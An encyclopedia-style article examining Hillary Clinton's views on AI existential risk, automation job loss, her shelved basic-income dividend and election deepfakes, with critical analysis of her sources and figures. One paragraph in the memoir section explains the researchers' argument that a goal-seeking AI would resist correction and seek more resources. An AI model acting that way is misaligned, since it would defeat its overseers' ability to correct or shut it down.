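# Hillary Clinton's views on AI risk, job loss and deepfakes

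## Clinton's career and her 2017 warning about artificial intelligence

Hillary Clinton is an American politician and author who has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) since her memoir of the 2016 presidential election, *What Happened* (2017). Her remarks concern machines that escape human control, workers who lose their jobs to automation, and faked video and audio in elections. She has no technical training, and most of what she says about AI draws on her years in government and her loss in the 2016 election.

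Clinton represented New York in the US Senate from 2001 to 2009 and served as Secretary of State from 2009 to 2013. She was the Democratic candidate for president in 2016 and lost to Donald Trump. During that campaign, Russian intelligence officers stole and leaked emails from her party and her campaign chairman, while Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media to damage her. Woodruff and Wellford reported that, in a PBS interview when her memoir came out, she complained that the White House was not leading efforts to expose how Russia had tried to destabilise American democracy. She now teaches at Columbia University. The speakers' list for the Aspen Institute's conference *AI's Impact on the 2024 Global Elections* (2024) describes her as professor of international and public affairs there and chair of the faculty advisory board of its Institute of Global Politics (IGP), which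 she helped to found.

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Human extinction qualifies, as would a permanent loss of human control over the future, but a factory explosion or a stock market crash does not. Politicians sometimes use "existential" more broadly. Kamala Harris, then vice president, argued in November 2023 that a faked image or a disinformation campaign can be existential for the person it targets. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024) described this as a broadening of the term. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video on request. ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, made it familiar to the public. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Clinton's 2017 warnings were about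 other things and came before the public had heard much of either technology.

### The passage in *What Happened*

Clinton discusses dangerous machines in seven sentences on page 241 of the memoir. She begins by writing that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla; Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others in 2015; Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft; and the physicist Stephen Hawking have all warned that AI might one day pose an "existential security threat". She then quotes Musk's line that AI is "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", which makes it fairly clear that by "existential" she means a threat to all of humanity. Security officials usually use the word for a threat that a state might not survive.

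She then asks readers whether they can think of a film in which machines start to think for themselves and everything turns out well. The joke has a point, but it isn't evidence, because a film about thinking machines needs some trouble to have a plot.

Clinton writes that she came home from every campaign trip to Silicon Valley "more alarmed about this". She does not name the people she met there or repeat what they told her. Manning's review of the book's remarks on technology, *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'*, quotes another line in which Clinton traces her worries to "a series of alarming conversations with leading technologists". Those worries covered self-driving cars and lost jobs as well as runaway machines.

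Clinton writes that her staff lived in fear that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, the first state to vote in the presidential primaries, and adds, "Maybe I should have." She concludes that, in any case, policy makers need to keep up with technology and stop "playing catch-up".

The alarm and the closing advice are Clinton's own, but she relies on the authority of four famous men for the claim that AI could threaten civilisation, and she never quite says that they are right. Her "in any case" also makes the advice independent of the threat, so a reader who thinks Musk is talking nonsense can still agree that legislators ought to understand new technology. The advice will seem thin to anyone who takes extinction seriously, because it calls only for keeping up with technology, and Clinton proposes no limit, law or agency in the passage.

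She also does not explain how machines would become dangerous. The closest she comes is the film image of machines that "start thinking for themselves", but researchers who worry about existential risk mostly describe the problem differently. They usually start by supposing that engineers build a system that is better than people at reaching goals. Its goal differs somewhat from what the engineers wanted, either because they specified it badly or because training instilled something similar but not the same. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more money and computers, so a capable enough system would tend to work against attempts to correct it. This argument does not require the machine to become conscious. Sceptics answer that such capable systems may be very far off, or that real systems will not pursue goals so single-mindedly. Clinton discusses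 none of this, so her passage offers little to readers who do not already trust the people named in its first sentence.

None of the four made his reputation in AI research, and Musk and Altman had a stake in an AI company. Other prominent people disagreed with them at the time. Shen (2017), in *Former U.S. CTO*, recalled that Musk's talk of "existential risk" that July had started an argument with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who was far more optimistic. Manning wrote that technologists and scientists were generally "notably less alarmist" than Musk. But Shen also quoted Megan Smith, the chief technology officer of the United States until January 2017, as saying that the "robot apocalypse" Hawking and Musk spoke of "could happen".

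In *Hillary Clinton says the U.S. isn't ready for the impact of AI*, Tracy quoted Hawking's view that superintelligent AI might be the "worst event in the history of our civilization." Hawking died a few months later, in March 2018. In 2023, Altman and Gates signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, Musk signed a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and founded his own AI company. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, also signed the extinction statement, so the contrast between worried businessmen and calm scientists is less convincing now.

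### What the 2016 campaign said about AI

Clinton's staff may have feared that she would warn about robots in Iowa. The campaign kept such warnings out of its public documents, which treat AI as an industry that America should lead.

*Hillary Clinton's Initiative on Technology and Innovation*, the agenda she launched on 28 June 2016 at a technology training centre in Denver, contains dozens of promises, including high-speed internet for every household by 2020, computer science lessons for every pupil, and a pause of up to three years on student loan payments for young entrepreneurs. It mentions machine learning, the technique of getting software to learn from data on which nearly all modern AI depends, twice. Clinton promised larger research budgets for agencies such as the National Science Foundation so that the country would continue to lead the world in supercomputing, green energy and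 machine learning. She also listed machine learning, between autonomous vehicles and blockchain, among the coming "technology revolutions" in which American innovators should be first. The agenda mentions driverless cars again as one of the benefits that faster wireless networks would support.

The agenda contains no warning about AI. The closest thing is a promise to update the safety net "as the nature of work in America changes", with benefits that workers could carry from job to job. But Clinton did say in general terms on the campaign trail that technology, along with trade, was displacing blue-collar workers.

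In July 2016, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told GeekWire it was sad that neither Clinton nor Trump had put automation on the agenda, though President Obama was talking about it and his White House was holding workshops on the social effects of AI. The following month, *Presidential Campaigns Are Talking Around The Robot In The Room* (2016), a piece by the public broadcaster NPR published by KPBS, pointed out that Clinton's web page on manufacturing promised apprenticeships and training but did not mention robots. Her major economic speech that August largely ignored technology, according to CIO. She also did not raise AI in her debates with Trump. According to Scientific American, no candidate mentioned it in a general election presidential debate until Harris did in September 2024.

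All this is consistent with the Iowa anecdote, but it is weaker evidence that Clinton was alarmed at the time. She described her fright only after the election, and the programme she published during the campaign has the opposite tone. She may well have been worried in private and decided, or let her staff decide, that voters would find the topic strange, but the record from 2016 is not enough to tell.

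### The Hugh Hewitt interview

Clinton discussed AI again on 22 November 2017, in a radio interview to promote the book. The conservative host, Hugh Hewitt, told her he regretted that her staff had not let her on his show during the campaign, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Clinton Takes 'Responsibility' for Campaign Attacking Reporters*. Much of the conversation was about 2016. The Washington Times (2017) led its report with her remark that she had fought the first "reality TV campaign", then covered her views of James Comey, the former FBI director, and of the Russia investigation. They discussed AI briefly near the end, after Hewitt asked her about "big tech".

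The most quoted words from that passage are "artificial intelligence is not our friend". Business Insider's *Artificial intelligence is not our friend* presented them as Clinton's own opinion in both its headline and its body. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hillary Clinton* has a fuller quotation, in which she told Hewitt that Gates, Musk and Hawking were giving a warning that the country failed to hear, and that "their alarm is artificial intelligence is not our friend". She was attributing the judgement to the three men (her book had also listed Altman). She then added, in a concession the headline left out, that AI "can assist us in many ways" provided that it is "properly understood and contained".

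Still, the headline was not wildly unfair to Clinton. She complained that the warning was going unheard, which implies that she did not think it was false, and she herself described the country as "racing headfirst into a new era". She thought the alarm deserved a hearing, but she did not tell Hewitt that AI was hostile or explain what containing it would involve.

Clinton then gave driverless cars and surveillance as examples, and did not describe an existential risk. She called the country "totally unprepared" for what driverless cars would do to people who drive for a living. She also asked what happens once household objects and everything else are connected to the internet, and all that people know, say and write is "recorded somewhere". She answered that "it can be manipulated against us."

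She tied this worry to the companies that hold the data. According to Business Insider, she considered the technology industry among the most admirable in the country but was uneasy about the personal information it was collecting. Companies could use that information to sell products, while others could use it to "stalk children", to spread pornography or, in elections, for "weaponizing information for political purposes". Facebook, Google and Twitter had testified to Congress weeks earlier about Russia's use of their platforms in 2016. Clinton, the losing candidate that year, told Hewitt that she did not think the companies had "come clean" about what had happened.

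This is a loose argument about AI because Clinton did not separate the uses of data that need AI from those that don't. Recording and storing what people write takes no AI, and neither does stalking someone whose address has leaked. AI matters afterward, when somebody wants to search through more recordings than people could ever read or listen to, or to work out from a person's data which message will persuade them. Clinton had a better basis for her claim about the election than for anything she said about thinking machines, because it described something that had already been done to her.

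Her one proposal was what she called a blue ribbon commission, the American name for a temporary panel of independent experts and prominent people. She told Hewitt that if she had become president, she would have brought together "people from all kinds of expertise" to say what America's policy on AI should be, because "we can't put the genie back in the bottle". In *Hillary Clinton Reveals How She Would Have Tackled the A.I. Era*, Brown cited the Warren Commission on the assassination of President Kennedy and the Iraq Study Group of 2006 as examples. Such panels investigate and make recommendations, which the president can ignore.

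Her June 2016 agenda promises a national commission on "digital security", but not one on AI. The digital security commission was to help technologists and the police work out how investigators could do their job without destroying people's privacy. Perhaps she thought of an AI commission later in the campaign, or chose not to mention it, as she did with the subject of robots. As far as the coverage shows, she first described it in public after she lost the election.

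### How commentators received the remarks

The most common complaint was that Clinton had treated several different fears as one. In *Hillary Clinton says America is 'totally unprepared' for the impact of AI* (2017), the technology site The Verge objected that Musk and Hawking worried mainly about superintelligent computers, while her examples were jobs and surveillance. It added that digital surveillance was well established before the recent boom in machine learning, and cited PRISM, a US government programme for collecting data from internet companies. Tracy also contrasted Clinton's examples with the fear of superhuman machines.

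The objection is mostly right. Clinton's book cites the four men for the danger they were warning about, but on the radio she cited them to support her worries about other dangers. Still, The Verge separated the two sets of worries too sharply, because Musk also expected robots to take people's jobs. Tracy noted that he saw a "pretty good chance" of it and thought governments would end up paying everyone a basic income, a regular cash payment with no conditions. The Verge also thought Clinton was "right to be worried" about employment.

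People who followed AI policy found Clinton's rank more striking than what she said. In *Issue 70* of his newsletter Import AI, Clark (2017) contrasted her idea for a commission with the inaction of the US government, which he called "quiet" while Britain and China were building institutions for a national AI policy. A remark cited by Brown supports his contrast. Steven Mnuchin, Trump's Treasury Secretary, had said that March that the loss of jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. Clark also reported that Britain had just announced an advisory centre on data ethics, and that the technology site The Register thought it would take a year or two to tell whether the centre was effective or just produced more paper. The same caution applies to Clinton's idea.

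In *Hillary Clinton's Narrow AI Take* (2017), a blogger was at first excited that such a well-known figure had raised the subject, but then frustrated that she had discussed AI as "a singular threat" to be met with a single policy. The blogger argued that AI affects warfare, policing, transport, privacy and employment, and that no one panel could write a unified policy for all of them.

This criticism is a little hard on Clinton, who had named more than one harm and asked for more than one kind of expert. But she had asked what America's policy on artificial intelligence should be, and the blogger was attacking the assumption that a country can have one AI policy. *Hillary Clinton's Narrow AI Take* proposed instead that everyone who writes laws, on any subject, should be taught about AI, though the blogger admitted to having no idea how to do it.

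## Job loss from automation and the "Alaska for America" dividend

Clinton's main example of job loss from automation is driving. She writes in *What Happened* that self-driving cars "could displace millions of truckers and taxi drivers". On Hewitt's radio show two months later, she added parcel couriers and "even Uber drivers", as Tracy reported, and asked, without giving an answer, what the country would do with the millions who "will no longer have a job".

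"Millions" is a fair estimate of the number of people at risk. The US Department of Commerce estimated in 2017 that about 3.8 million Americans operated vehicles for a living. They may not all lose their jobs, because many do more than drive. Lorry drivers also secure loads, inspect brakes and deal with customers, and couriers carry parcels to the door. A company that buys driverless vehicles still needs people to do those tasks.

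In the book, Clinton reports that technologists in Silicon Valley warned her that this might be the first technological revolution to destroy more jobs than it creates. As a historical example, she cites the loss of about 400,000 American steelworkers' jobs between 1962 and 2005. She blames new technology more than Chinese competition, because mills learned to make the same amount of steel with fewer people. She gives no source, but the dates and the number match a 2015 paper by the economists Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker, who traced much of the industry's productivity gains to the minimill, a plant that melts scrap in electric furnaces.

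She then says that the same thing has happened in many industries, but this claim is weaker. Other economists have estimated that Chinese imports alone caused the loss of at least two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, so trade also did considerable damage.

Clinton also argues, more cautiously, that even if the technologists are wrong and new industries replace every lost job, the "speed and breadth of the changes" will upset millions of lives. A 55-year-old trucker, for example, gains little from a new software testing job in another state. Clinton thinks stopping the technology would cause more problems than it solved.

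### The estimate of one man in three

Clinton cites "some economists" as predicting that automation could put a third of American men aged 25 to 54 out of work by 2050. She doesn't name them, but the figure almost certainly comes from Lawrence Summers, who was Treasury Secretary under her husband. The age group, date and fraction all match a 2016 column he wrote for the Washington Post, which Michigan Future's *More and more American men not working* quotes at length.

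To reach the figure, Summers first extended the existing trend in a straight line, which gave about a quarter of men in that age group not working at any given moment by mid-century. He then raised this to "more than one-third" on his own judgement, because he expected technology to destroy jobs faster and doubted that workers' education and health would improve again as much as they had. He also thought that not working was contagious, and that falling marriage rates would raise the share further because unmarried men are much more likely to be out of work.

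Automation is only one of those reasons, and the trend also has many causes. Summers told Axios that 5% of men in this age group were jobless in 1968 and 15% at the time of the interview. Axios added that mass incarceration might explain part of the rise, since employers avoid former prisoners. Clinton therefore presented a forecast of how many men would be out of work for any reason as a forecast of how many would be out of work because of automation.

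Summers was not consistent about the number either. In *Men without work*, a book review, he gave a quarter if current trends continued. He told Axios that current trends might produce a third, and that this was before self-driving vehicles had replaced "a single driver". In his column, however, the loss of drivers was one of the reasons for going above a quarter. A straight line through his two points, 5% in 1968 and 15% in 2017, reaches only about 22% in 2050. Joblessness would have to grow nearly three times as fast as it did from 1968 to 2017 to reach a third by then.

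The trend on which Summers based his forecast for 2050 has stalled. About 14% of men aged 25 to 54 were without work in 2024, slightly fewer than when he spoke. This does not refute the forecast, particularly since he expected the damage to speed up.

### Drivers and office workers since 2017

By the spring of 2025, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was selling more than 250,000 driverless taxi rides a week in several American cities. Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston that spring with nobody in the driver's seat, but within weeks it put an observer back there at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

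The mass job losses among drivers have not happened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in 2016 and a little over 2 million in 2024. Clinton gave no date for her prediction, so it may still come true, and taxi drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have more reason to worry than long-distance truckers. But if the government had taken her warning literally in 2017 and paid truckers to retrain, it would have moved them out of an occupation that was about to grow.

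A report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios (*1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to people employers never hired, and named AI as a possible cause.

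AI is only a possible cause of the gap, because heavy hiring just after the pandemic and the higher interest rates that followed could also explain it. Part of the gap also depends on how far one trusts the old trend. If AI caused a good share of it, Clinton was right that the technology would reduce employment but wrong about which workers would be affected. Her examples were truckers, cab drivers and steelworkers, not graduates applying for junior office jobs that no longer exist. Help for laid-off workers would not reach those graduates.

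### What she proposed before the memoir

Clinton had faced the question of what to do about automation at least three times before she published the book. At Google in 2014, an audience member asked how she would deal with computers that replace workers. VentureBeat's *Watch Hillary Clinton tell Googlers her one solution to fix inequality* reported that she admitted she had no "quick, glib answer" and hesitantly suggested "subsidized employment", in which the government pays businesses to keep people on. She said more firmly that telling everyone to get used to it was not enough.

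The next year, a questioner asked her about a negative income tax, under which the tax authority pays people who earn less than a set amount. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), which tracks such proposals worldwide, noted that she did not directly endorse it. She talked instead about benefits that do not depend on a single employer.

Clinton's clearest statement came in an interview with LinkedIn's Daniel Roth, published on 28 June 2016, the day she launched her technology agenda. Asked about basic income, she said she was "not ready to go there". According to BIEN (2016), she preferred job creation and a larger earned income tax credit, which tops up the wages of low-paid workers and pays nothing to people without a job. She called basic income "just giving up" and said the people who produce income would be handing it to others who "don't really have to do anything anymore". She didn't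 think this worked for a democracy or for most people.

Nothing in the memoir suggests that she had said any of this. She writes enthusiastically for a page about paying every American a basic income, and admits that she had tried to put one in her platform.

### How "Alaska for America" would have worked

The idea came from *With Liberty and Dividends for All*, a book by Peter Barnes that Clinton read before she ran for president. Barnes, an entrepreneur who co-founded a telephone company, argues that everyone has a right to income from wealth that nobody in particular created. He borrowed the principle from Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution. In 1797, Paine proposed that landowners pay rent into a national fund, which would give every man and woman a sum at 21 and a yearly pension from the age of 50. Barnes extends this from land to the atmosphere, the financial system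 and much else. Businesses would pay to use these things, and every legal resident would get an equal share of the proceeds.

His model is the Alaska Permanent Fund dividend, a yearly payment Alaska has made to its residents since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The state puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the fund, invests the money in shares, bonds and other assets, and pays out part of the earnings. Every resident gets the same amount, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

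Clinton describes a national version called "Alaska for America". The government would start with what it already charges for oil and gas from public land and for the airwaves that broadcasters and phone companies use. She concedes that this "gets you only so far", so the government would also treat the financial system and the air as shared resources. It would tax financial transactions, taking a small percentage of each sale of shares, bonds and similar assets, and charge companies for the carbon they emit. The money would build up a fund, which would then pay every citizen "a modest basic income every year".

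Barnes himself had proposed the financial transactions tax that BIEN presented as Clinton's addition to his plan. Dylan Matthews of Vox quoted Barnes's case for fees on "pollution and speculation" in an article that a reader copied into dagblog's *His 2020 Campaign Message*. Clinton's contribution was the name and the weeks that she, her husband and her policy staff spent finding out whether a campaign could promise the plan.

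In the book, Clinton introduces the dividend after arguing that programmes which benefit everyone, such as Social Security, survive better politically than programmes for the poor, which opponents can easily stigmatise. She says the dividend would give people cash and a feeling of being "part of something bigger than ourselves". Two paragraphs later, she cites automation as an example of why the country needs to think "outside the box", but she never says the dividend would help with it. Manning noted at the time that Clinton barely discussed whether the two were connected.

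Barnes connects the dividend to automation, which he lists among the reasons there will never again be enough well-paid jobs to support a large middle class. Clinton read that argument and may have agreed with it, but she describes the dividend as a way to raise incomes and hold the country together.

This also means the LinkedIn interview contradicts the memoir less than it seems to. A payment of $2,000 a year is too small to live on, so Clinton's complaint about people who no longer have to do anything hardly applies to a dividend like Alaska's. It applies to a basic income large enough to replace work. She could consistently have wanted the small payment and rejected the large one, although Business Insider, in an article on the abandoned plan, called the memoir an apparent reversal. She didn't try to explain the difference to Roth, which would have been hard after she had shelved the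 small payment.

### Why the campaign dropped it

In the book, Clinton writes that the campaign judged the idea "exciting but not realistic" because a "meaningful" dividend would have required either many new taxes or "cannibalizing other important programs". She gave Ezra Klein two more reasons in *What Hillary Clinton really thinks* (Vox, 2017), the interview that accompanied the book. She said most people outside Alaska had no idea what Alaska did, so they found the proposal hard to grasp. She also worried that a payment funded by oil and gas would "perversely encourage" more drilling, since every voter would have a stake in it. Business Insider treated this last worry as decisive, but the book doesn't mention it.

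Her regret is milder than some headlines suggested. She still calls dropping the plan "the responsible decision", but wonders whether she should have adopted it as a long-term goal and "figured out the details later".

The campaign published no figures, so those below are a reconstruction. The United States had about 323 million people in 2016. The last column assumes that the fund pays out 4% of its value each year, roughly what a cautious endowment can spend without shrinking.

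| Yearly payment per person | Cost per year | Fund needed at a 4% payout |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $323 billion | $8.1 trillion |
| $2,000 | $646 billion | $16.2 trillion |

The American economy produced a little under $19 trillion that year. Alaska could build such a fund because it had a lot of oil and very few people.

The two big taxes would have raised far too little, at least at the rates the Congressional Budget Office examined. In December 2016 it estimated that a carbon tax of $25 a tonne would raise about $977 billion over ten years, and a 0.1% tax on financial transactions about $707 billion. Together that averages $168 billion a year, or about $520 a person. If the government saved all of it instead of paying it out, and earned 4% a year, it would need about 27 years to build even the smaller fund.

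Supporters of dividends used much larger numbers. Common Dreams' *Another Fight For 15* (2015) estimated that a carbon tax would raise $300 billion a year and a tax on financial speculation $350 billion, enough to pay each person $2,000. Barnes's essay *Why you have the right to a $5K dividend from Uncle Sam* called for more, and paying everyone $5,000 would have cost $1.6 trillion a year. The revenue would depend on the tax rates and on how much trading continued once each trade cost more. Clinton's staff would have been reckless to promise cheques based on the optimistic figures.

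A writer on a University of Bath blog replied that a carbon tax strong enough to keep global warming below 2°C would by itself pay for a dividend as large as Alaska's. The arithmetic seems right. American energy use released about 5.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2016, so a tax of a little over $60 a tonne would have matched Alaska's $1,022 payment that year if emissions had not fallen. But a carbon tax is meant to reduce emissions, which would eventually reduce its revenue.

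A high carbon tax also conflicted with Clinton's pledge to spare upper-middle-class families new costs. She writes that her campaign considered a carbon dividend, which would return all the revenue to the public, like the one the former Republican Treasury Secretaries James Baker and Hank Paulson later proposed. She couldn't make it work without adding to those families' costs. Her evidence that the approach succeeds is poor. She credits a conservative Swedish government with a similar programme in 1991, but Social Democrats passed Sweden's carbon tax, and Sweden does not pay the proceeds to its citizens as a dividend.

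### Objections from the right and the left

Reason's *Hillary Clinton's Flirtation with the Universal Basic Income* objected to the word "cannibalizing". For libertarians, eliminating other programmes is "a feature, not a bug", because one simple payment could replace several bureaucracies and might cost less. But if a programme spends $10,000 on each of the neediest tenth of the population, sharing the same budget among everyone gives each person $1,000, and the neediest lose $9,000. Clinton had good reason to treat this as a drawback. Reason's argument works better for a basic income big enough to live on, which she was not considering.

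Jacobin's *The Case Against a Basic Income* (2017) objected that a basic income would "shore up the market" when the left needs ideas that shrink it. On this view, free health care is better than cash because it removes the need to buy care. A payment of $1,000 would do little to settle this disagreement about what governments should provide.

Jeff Spross thought, in The Week's *This Hillary Clinton would've won*, that she gave up too early. He suggested the government could have borrowed more, or bought a portfolio of shares and paid the dividend from its returns. Or she could have started with whatever the new taxes raised and let the payment grow. The last suggestion is the best. About $520 a person is less than Alaska pays, but it is more than $2,000 for a family of four, and it needs no fund. The share portfolio would still leave the problem of funding, since somebody has to pay for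 the shares.

Sam Altman, one of the four men Clinton's book cites on the dangers of AI, later suggested a way around that problem. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed that large companies hand over 2.5% of their value in shares every year, with a similar tax on private land. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to all adults. Altman explicitly presented his plan as a response to AI taking over work, but Clinton had not presented her dividend that way.

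Spross's claim that the plan would have won Clinton the election can't be tested. She told Klein that people didn't understand the idea when her team explained it, which gives some reason to doubt the claim.

### What the dividend did in Alaska

Alaska's dividend provides evidence on the worry Clinton raised with LinkedIn, that people given free money will stop working. Damon Jones of the University of Chicago and Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania studied its effect on employment in a February 2018 working paper. Nearly every Alaskan receives the dividend, which left no comparison group within the state, so they compared employment in Alaska after the payments began in 1982 with employment in a weighted mixture of other states that had resembled Alaska before then.

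Harris Public Policy's *Harris Research on Alaska-Run Program Studies Effects of Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018) reports that Alaska's dividend had no significant effect on total employment. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. Jones's explanation is that some people probably work less when they get a cheque, but everyone spends the money, so shops and restaurants need more staff. Consistent with this, employment fell in businesses that sell outside Alaska, which gain little from local spending, but not in those that serve Alaskans.

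This is good evidence that a dividend of Alaska's size does not cause large numbers of people to stop working. It is weaker evidence about Clinton's version, because Alaska's money comes from oil, while hers would have come largely from new taxes, which take spending out of the economy as the dividend puts it back in. Jones and Marinescu called for research on how the source of funding changes the result. The Vox article on dagblog cites a study of a larger cash dividend in Iran, which was introduced in 2011 and was worth about 29% of the median household's income. The study found no appreciable effect on how much people worked.

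The dividend had a larger effect on Alaska's politics, which Robyn Sundlee describes in an article on the site of Brown University's Watson Institute. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have given, to keep paying for state services. Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, ran for governor in 2018 on a promise of up to $6,700 for each resident and won easily, but he could not find the money and Alaskans got $1,600. He vetoed $444 million of state spending. He restored some of it after opponents threatened a recall vote, but the ferries, the state university and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, still took large cuts.

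Sundlee had managed a Democratic legislator's campaign in the state, so she is not a neutral observer of Dunleavy. She also concedes that the federal government can borrow in ways that Alaska can't. But her account supports Spross's belief that promising cash wins votes, at least among people who already receive the cheque. It also closely matches the cannibalizing that Clinton feared.

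## Deepfakes and election disinformation

Clinton told Hewitt in 2017 that personal data could become a weapon in elections, but by 2024 she was more worried about fake video. She explained why on 28 March 2024 at Columbia University, where the IGP and the Aspen Institute held an afternoon of panels on AI and that year's elections. She spoke on the first panel, chaired the second and closed the event by interviewing Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google (Aspen Digital, 2024).

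As Secretary of State in 2011, Clinton criticised the Russian parliamentary election as fraudulent. Tens of thousands of Russians protested, and Vladimir Putin publicly blamed her. She says his efforts to "undermine and take me down" began then. In their January 2017 assessment of Russian interference, American intelligence agencies also gave Putin's blaming her for the protests as a motive.

Clinton said that in 2016 memes, false stories and videos about her filled the "so-called dark web" and then "jumped into how we communicate", through Facebook and Twitter feeds. Her campaign knew something was happening but did not understand it. She thinks the disinformation worked, because some people still believe she did terrible things they read about online.

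Clinton called the methods of 2016 "primitive". She said the people who faked video of her had to hire a lookalike and film her from behind. With AI they no longer need a double, because "they can take me", and they have "such a library of stuff about me", which they use to practise. She called a fake that viewers cannot tell from the truth a "totally different level of threat".

Clinton lived through the 2016 campaign, so she has firsthand knowledge of what her staff knew and when. Her claim about the practising is hearsay from "students and experts in this", whom she did not name, and she did not say who was doing it. Her other claims are predictions. She said people were already planning to disrupt elections around the world, and later that other states were joining Russia because interference "looks like it works", but she gave no examples from 2024.

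Clinton said little about being a target herself, except that defamatory videos are "no fun". She spoke at more length about women in general, saying that online misogyny had frightened women in politics, journalism and universities and had led to some violence. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, said on the same panel that she had seen only one AI fake of herself, which gave her the body of the video game heroine Lara Croft. She joked that she liked it, then reconsidered because similar images harm women and girls.

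### The look-alike of 2016

The general part of Clinton's account is well supported. In February 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice charged 13 Russians over the work of the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that paid staff to pose as Americans online. According to the indictment, an internal outline from February 2016 included the instruction to "use any opportunity to criticize Hillary", and that September a reviewer complained that one Facebook group had too few posts against her. The agency bought advertisements that called her "a Satan" and accused her of voter fraud, and it urged Black Americans not to vote. But it posted directly on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, so this material did not have to spread from the dark web first.

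Evidence of the look-alike is harder to find. The closest match comes from Alan Baskaev, a former employee of the agency, who told the Russian channel TV Rain in 2017 that it had hired two actors to fake a sex tape of Clinton and Barack Obama. The Associated Press described this as an abortive attempt and could not confirm the story. He worked there only from November 2014 to April 2015, according to The Daily Beast's *Russia’s Troll Factory Made ‘Hillary Clinton’ Sex Tape, Ex-Worker Claims*, so he was describing a time before the election year. He laughed at the idea that anyone would believe the tape. Neither report mentions a woman filmed from behind.

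The agency paid an American to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform at a Florida rally in August 2016, and paid another to build a cage on a lorry. Nobody could have mistaken this mockery for the candidate herself. Clinton may have seen videos that never became public, or merged several stories in her memory. One unconfirmed tape is not enough evidence for her claim that there were "all kinds of videos".

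Her comparison between then and now does not depend on the double. The Associated Press described another of the agency's videos, in which a supposed American soldier shoots a Quran. His uniform was misshapen and his accent was so heavy that viewers could hardly understand him. The BBC's Russian service identified him as a bartender in St Petersburg. Present-day AI could fix both the uniform and the accent.

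Gregory Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between seeing the Russian campaign's posts and changes in attitudes or votes. Their study, published in Nature Communications in 2023, compared the survey answers of about 1,500 American Twitter users with the Russian posts in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of the heavily exposed users were already strong Republicans.

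That study doesn't cover Facebook or the stolen emails. Political communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued in her book *Cyberwar* (2018) that the leaks probably changed news coverage enough to help elect Trump. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election, so even a small effect could have mattered. But Clinton's own evidence, that people still believe bad things about her, doesn't distinguish the Russians' effect from that of her American opponents, who had been attacking her for 25 years.

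### The fake endorsement of Ron DeSantis

On 11 April 2023, a Twitter account called Ramble_Rants posted a video in which Clinton appeared to tell the news channel MSNBC that she liked Ron DeSantis "a lot". DeSantis, the governor of Florida, was about to run against Trump for the Republican presidential nomination. According to Snopes, the fake Clinton praised him because he "does what he's told" and finished with "Hail Hydra", the salute of a terrorist organisation in Marvel's superhero stories. The account's owner admitted in replies that the video was fake and credited another user, C3PMeme, with helping to make it. Thalen's *Trump fans try to ding Ron DeSantis with fake Hillary Clinton endorsement* reported that both users supported Trump.

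Malashenko (2023) explained in *Fact Check* that the video's makers added a deepfake voice to real footage of an interview Clinton gave to NBC's Today programme in December 2021. Thalen found that the video had more than 400,000 views soon after it appeared, and Sellers (2023) reported in *FACT CHECK* that it had over 700,000 six days after the first post, but nobody knows how many viewers believed it.

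Snopes traced the original footage, and by the next day a Twitter user had written a warning note that cited Snopes (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). But Malashenko was still correcting the claim in July.

The fake video of Clinton praising DeSantis confirms that forgers can now imitate Clinton's own likeness instead of using a double. But its makers supported an American candidate, and they were targeting DeSantis, since praise from a Democrat would embarrass him among Republican voters. Clinton didn't mention the video at Columbia, although it would have been a better example than the woman with her back to the camera.

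Clinton's point about the library of recordings is partly right. Software that imitates a face or voice has to learn from examples, and decades of her speeches are available to anyone. But by 2024, forgers needed very little material. The day after the event, OpenAI described a tool that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, which made a town official with one speech online almost as easy to imitate as Clinton.

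The recordings also help people detect fakes. In 2019, Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues used hours of genuine video of Clinton and four other politicians to train software to recognise how each of them moves their face and head while speaking, so that it could spot an impostor. Some of the practising Clinton had heard about may have been such research.

### What the other speakers expected

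Clint Watts, who ran Microsoft's threat analysis centre, was less worried than Clinton about fakes of famous people. He said that when a faked video of a well-known politician appears in public, plenty of viewers know how that person walks and talks, and somebody usually recognises the original footage. He expected that "the simplest manipulations will travel the furthest". In the previous few months, the most effective Russian trick had been to put a real news organisation's logo on a picture.

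Clinton's use of herself as the example is a problem because her fame gives forgers a more knowledgeable audience as well as more material. Watts worried more about fake audio, which offers fewer clues, and about private messages, where nobody else can object. An unknown election worker would be a more effective target than a presidential candidate. He also thought the most effective fakes were real material with a little fakery mixed in, and the DeSantis video fits that description.

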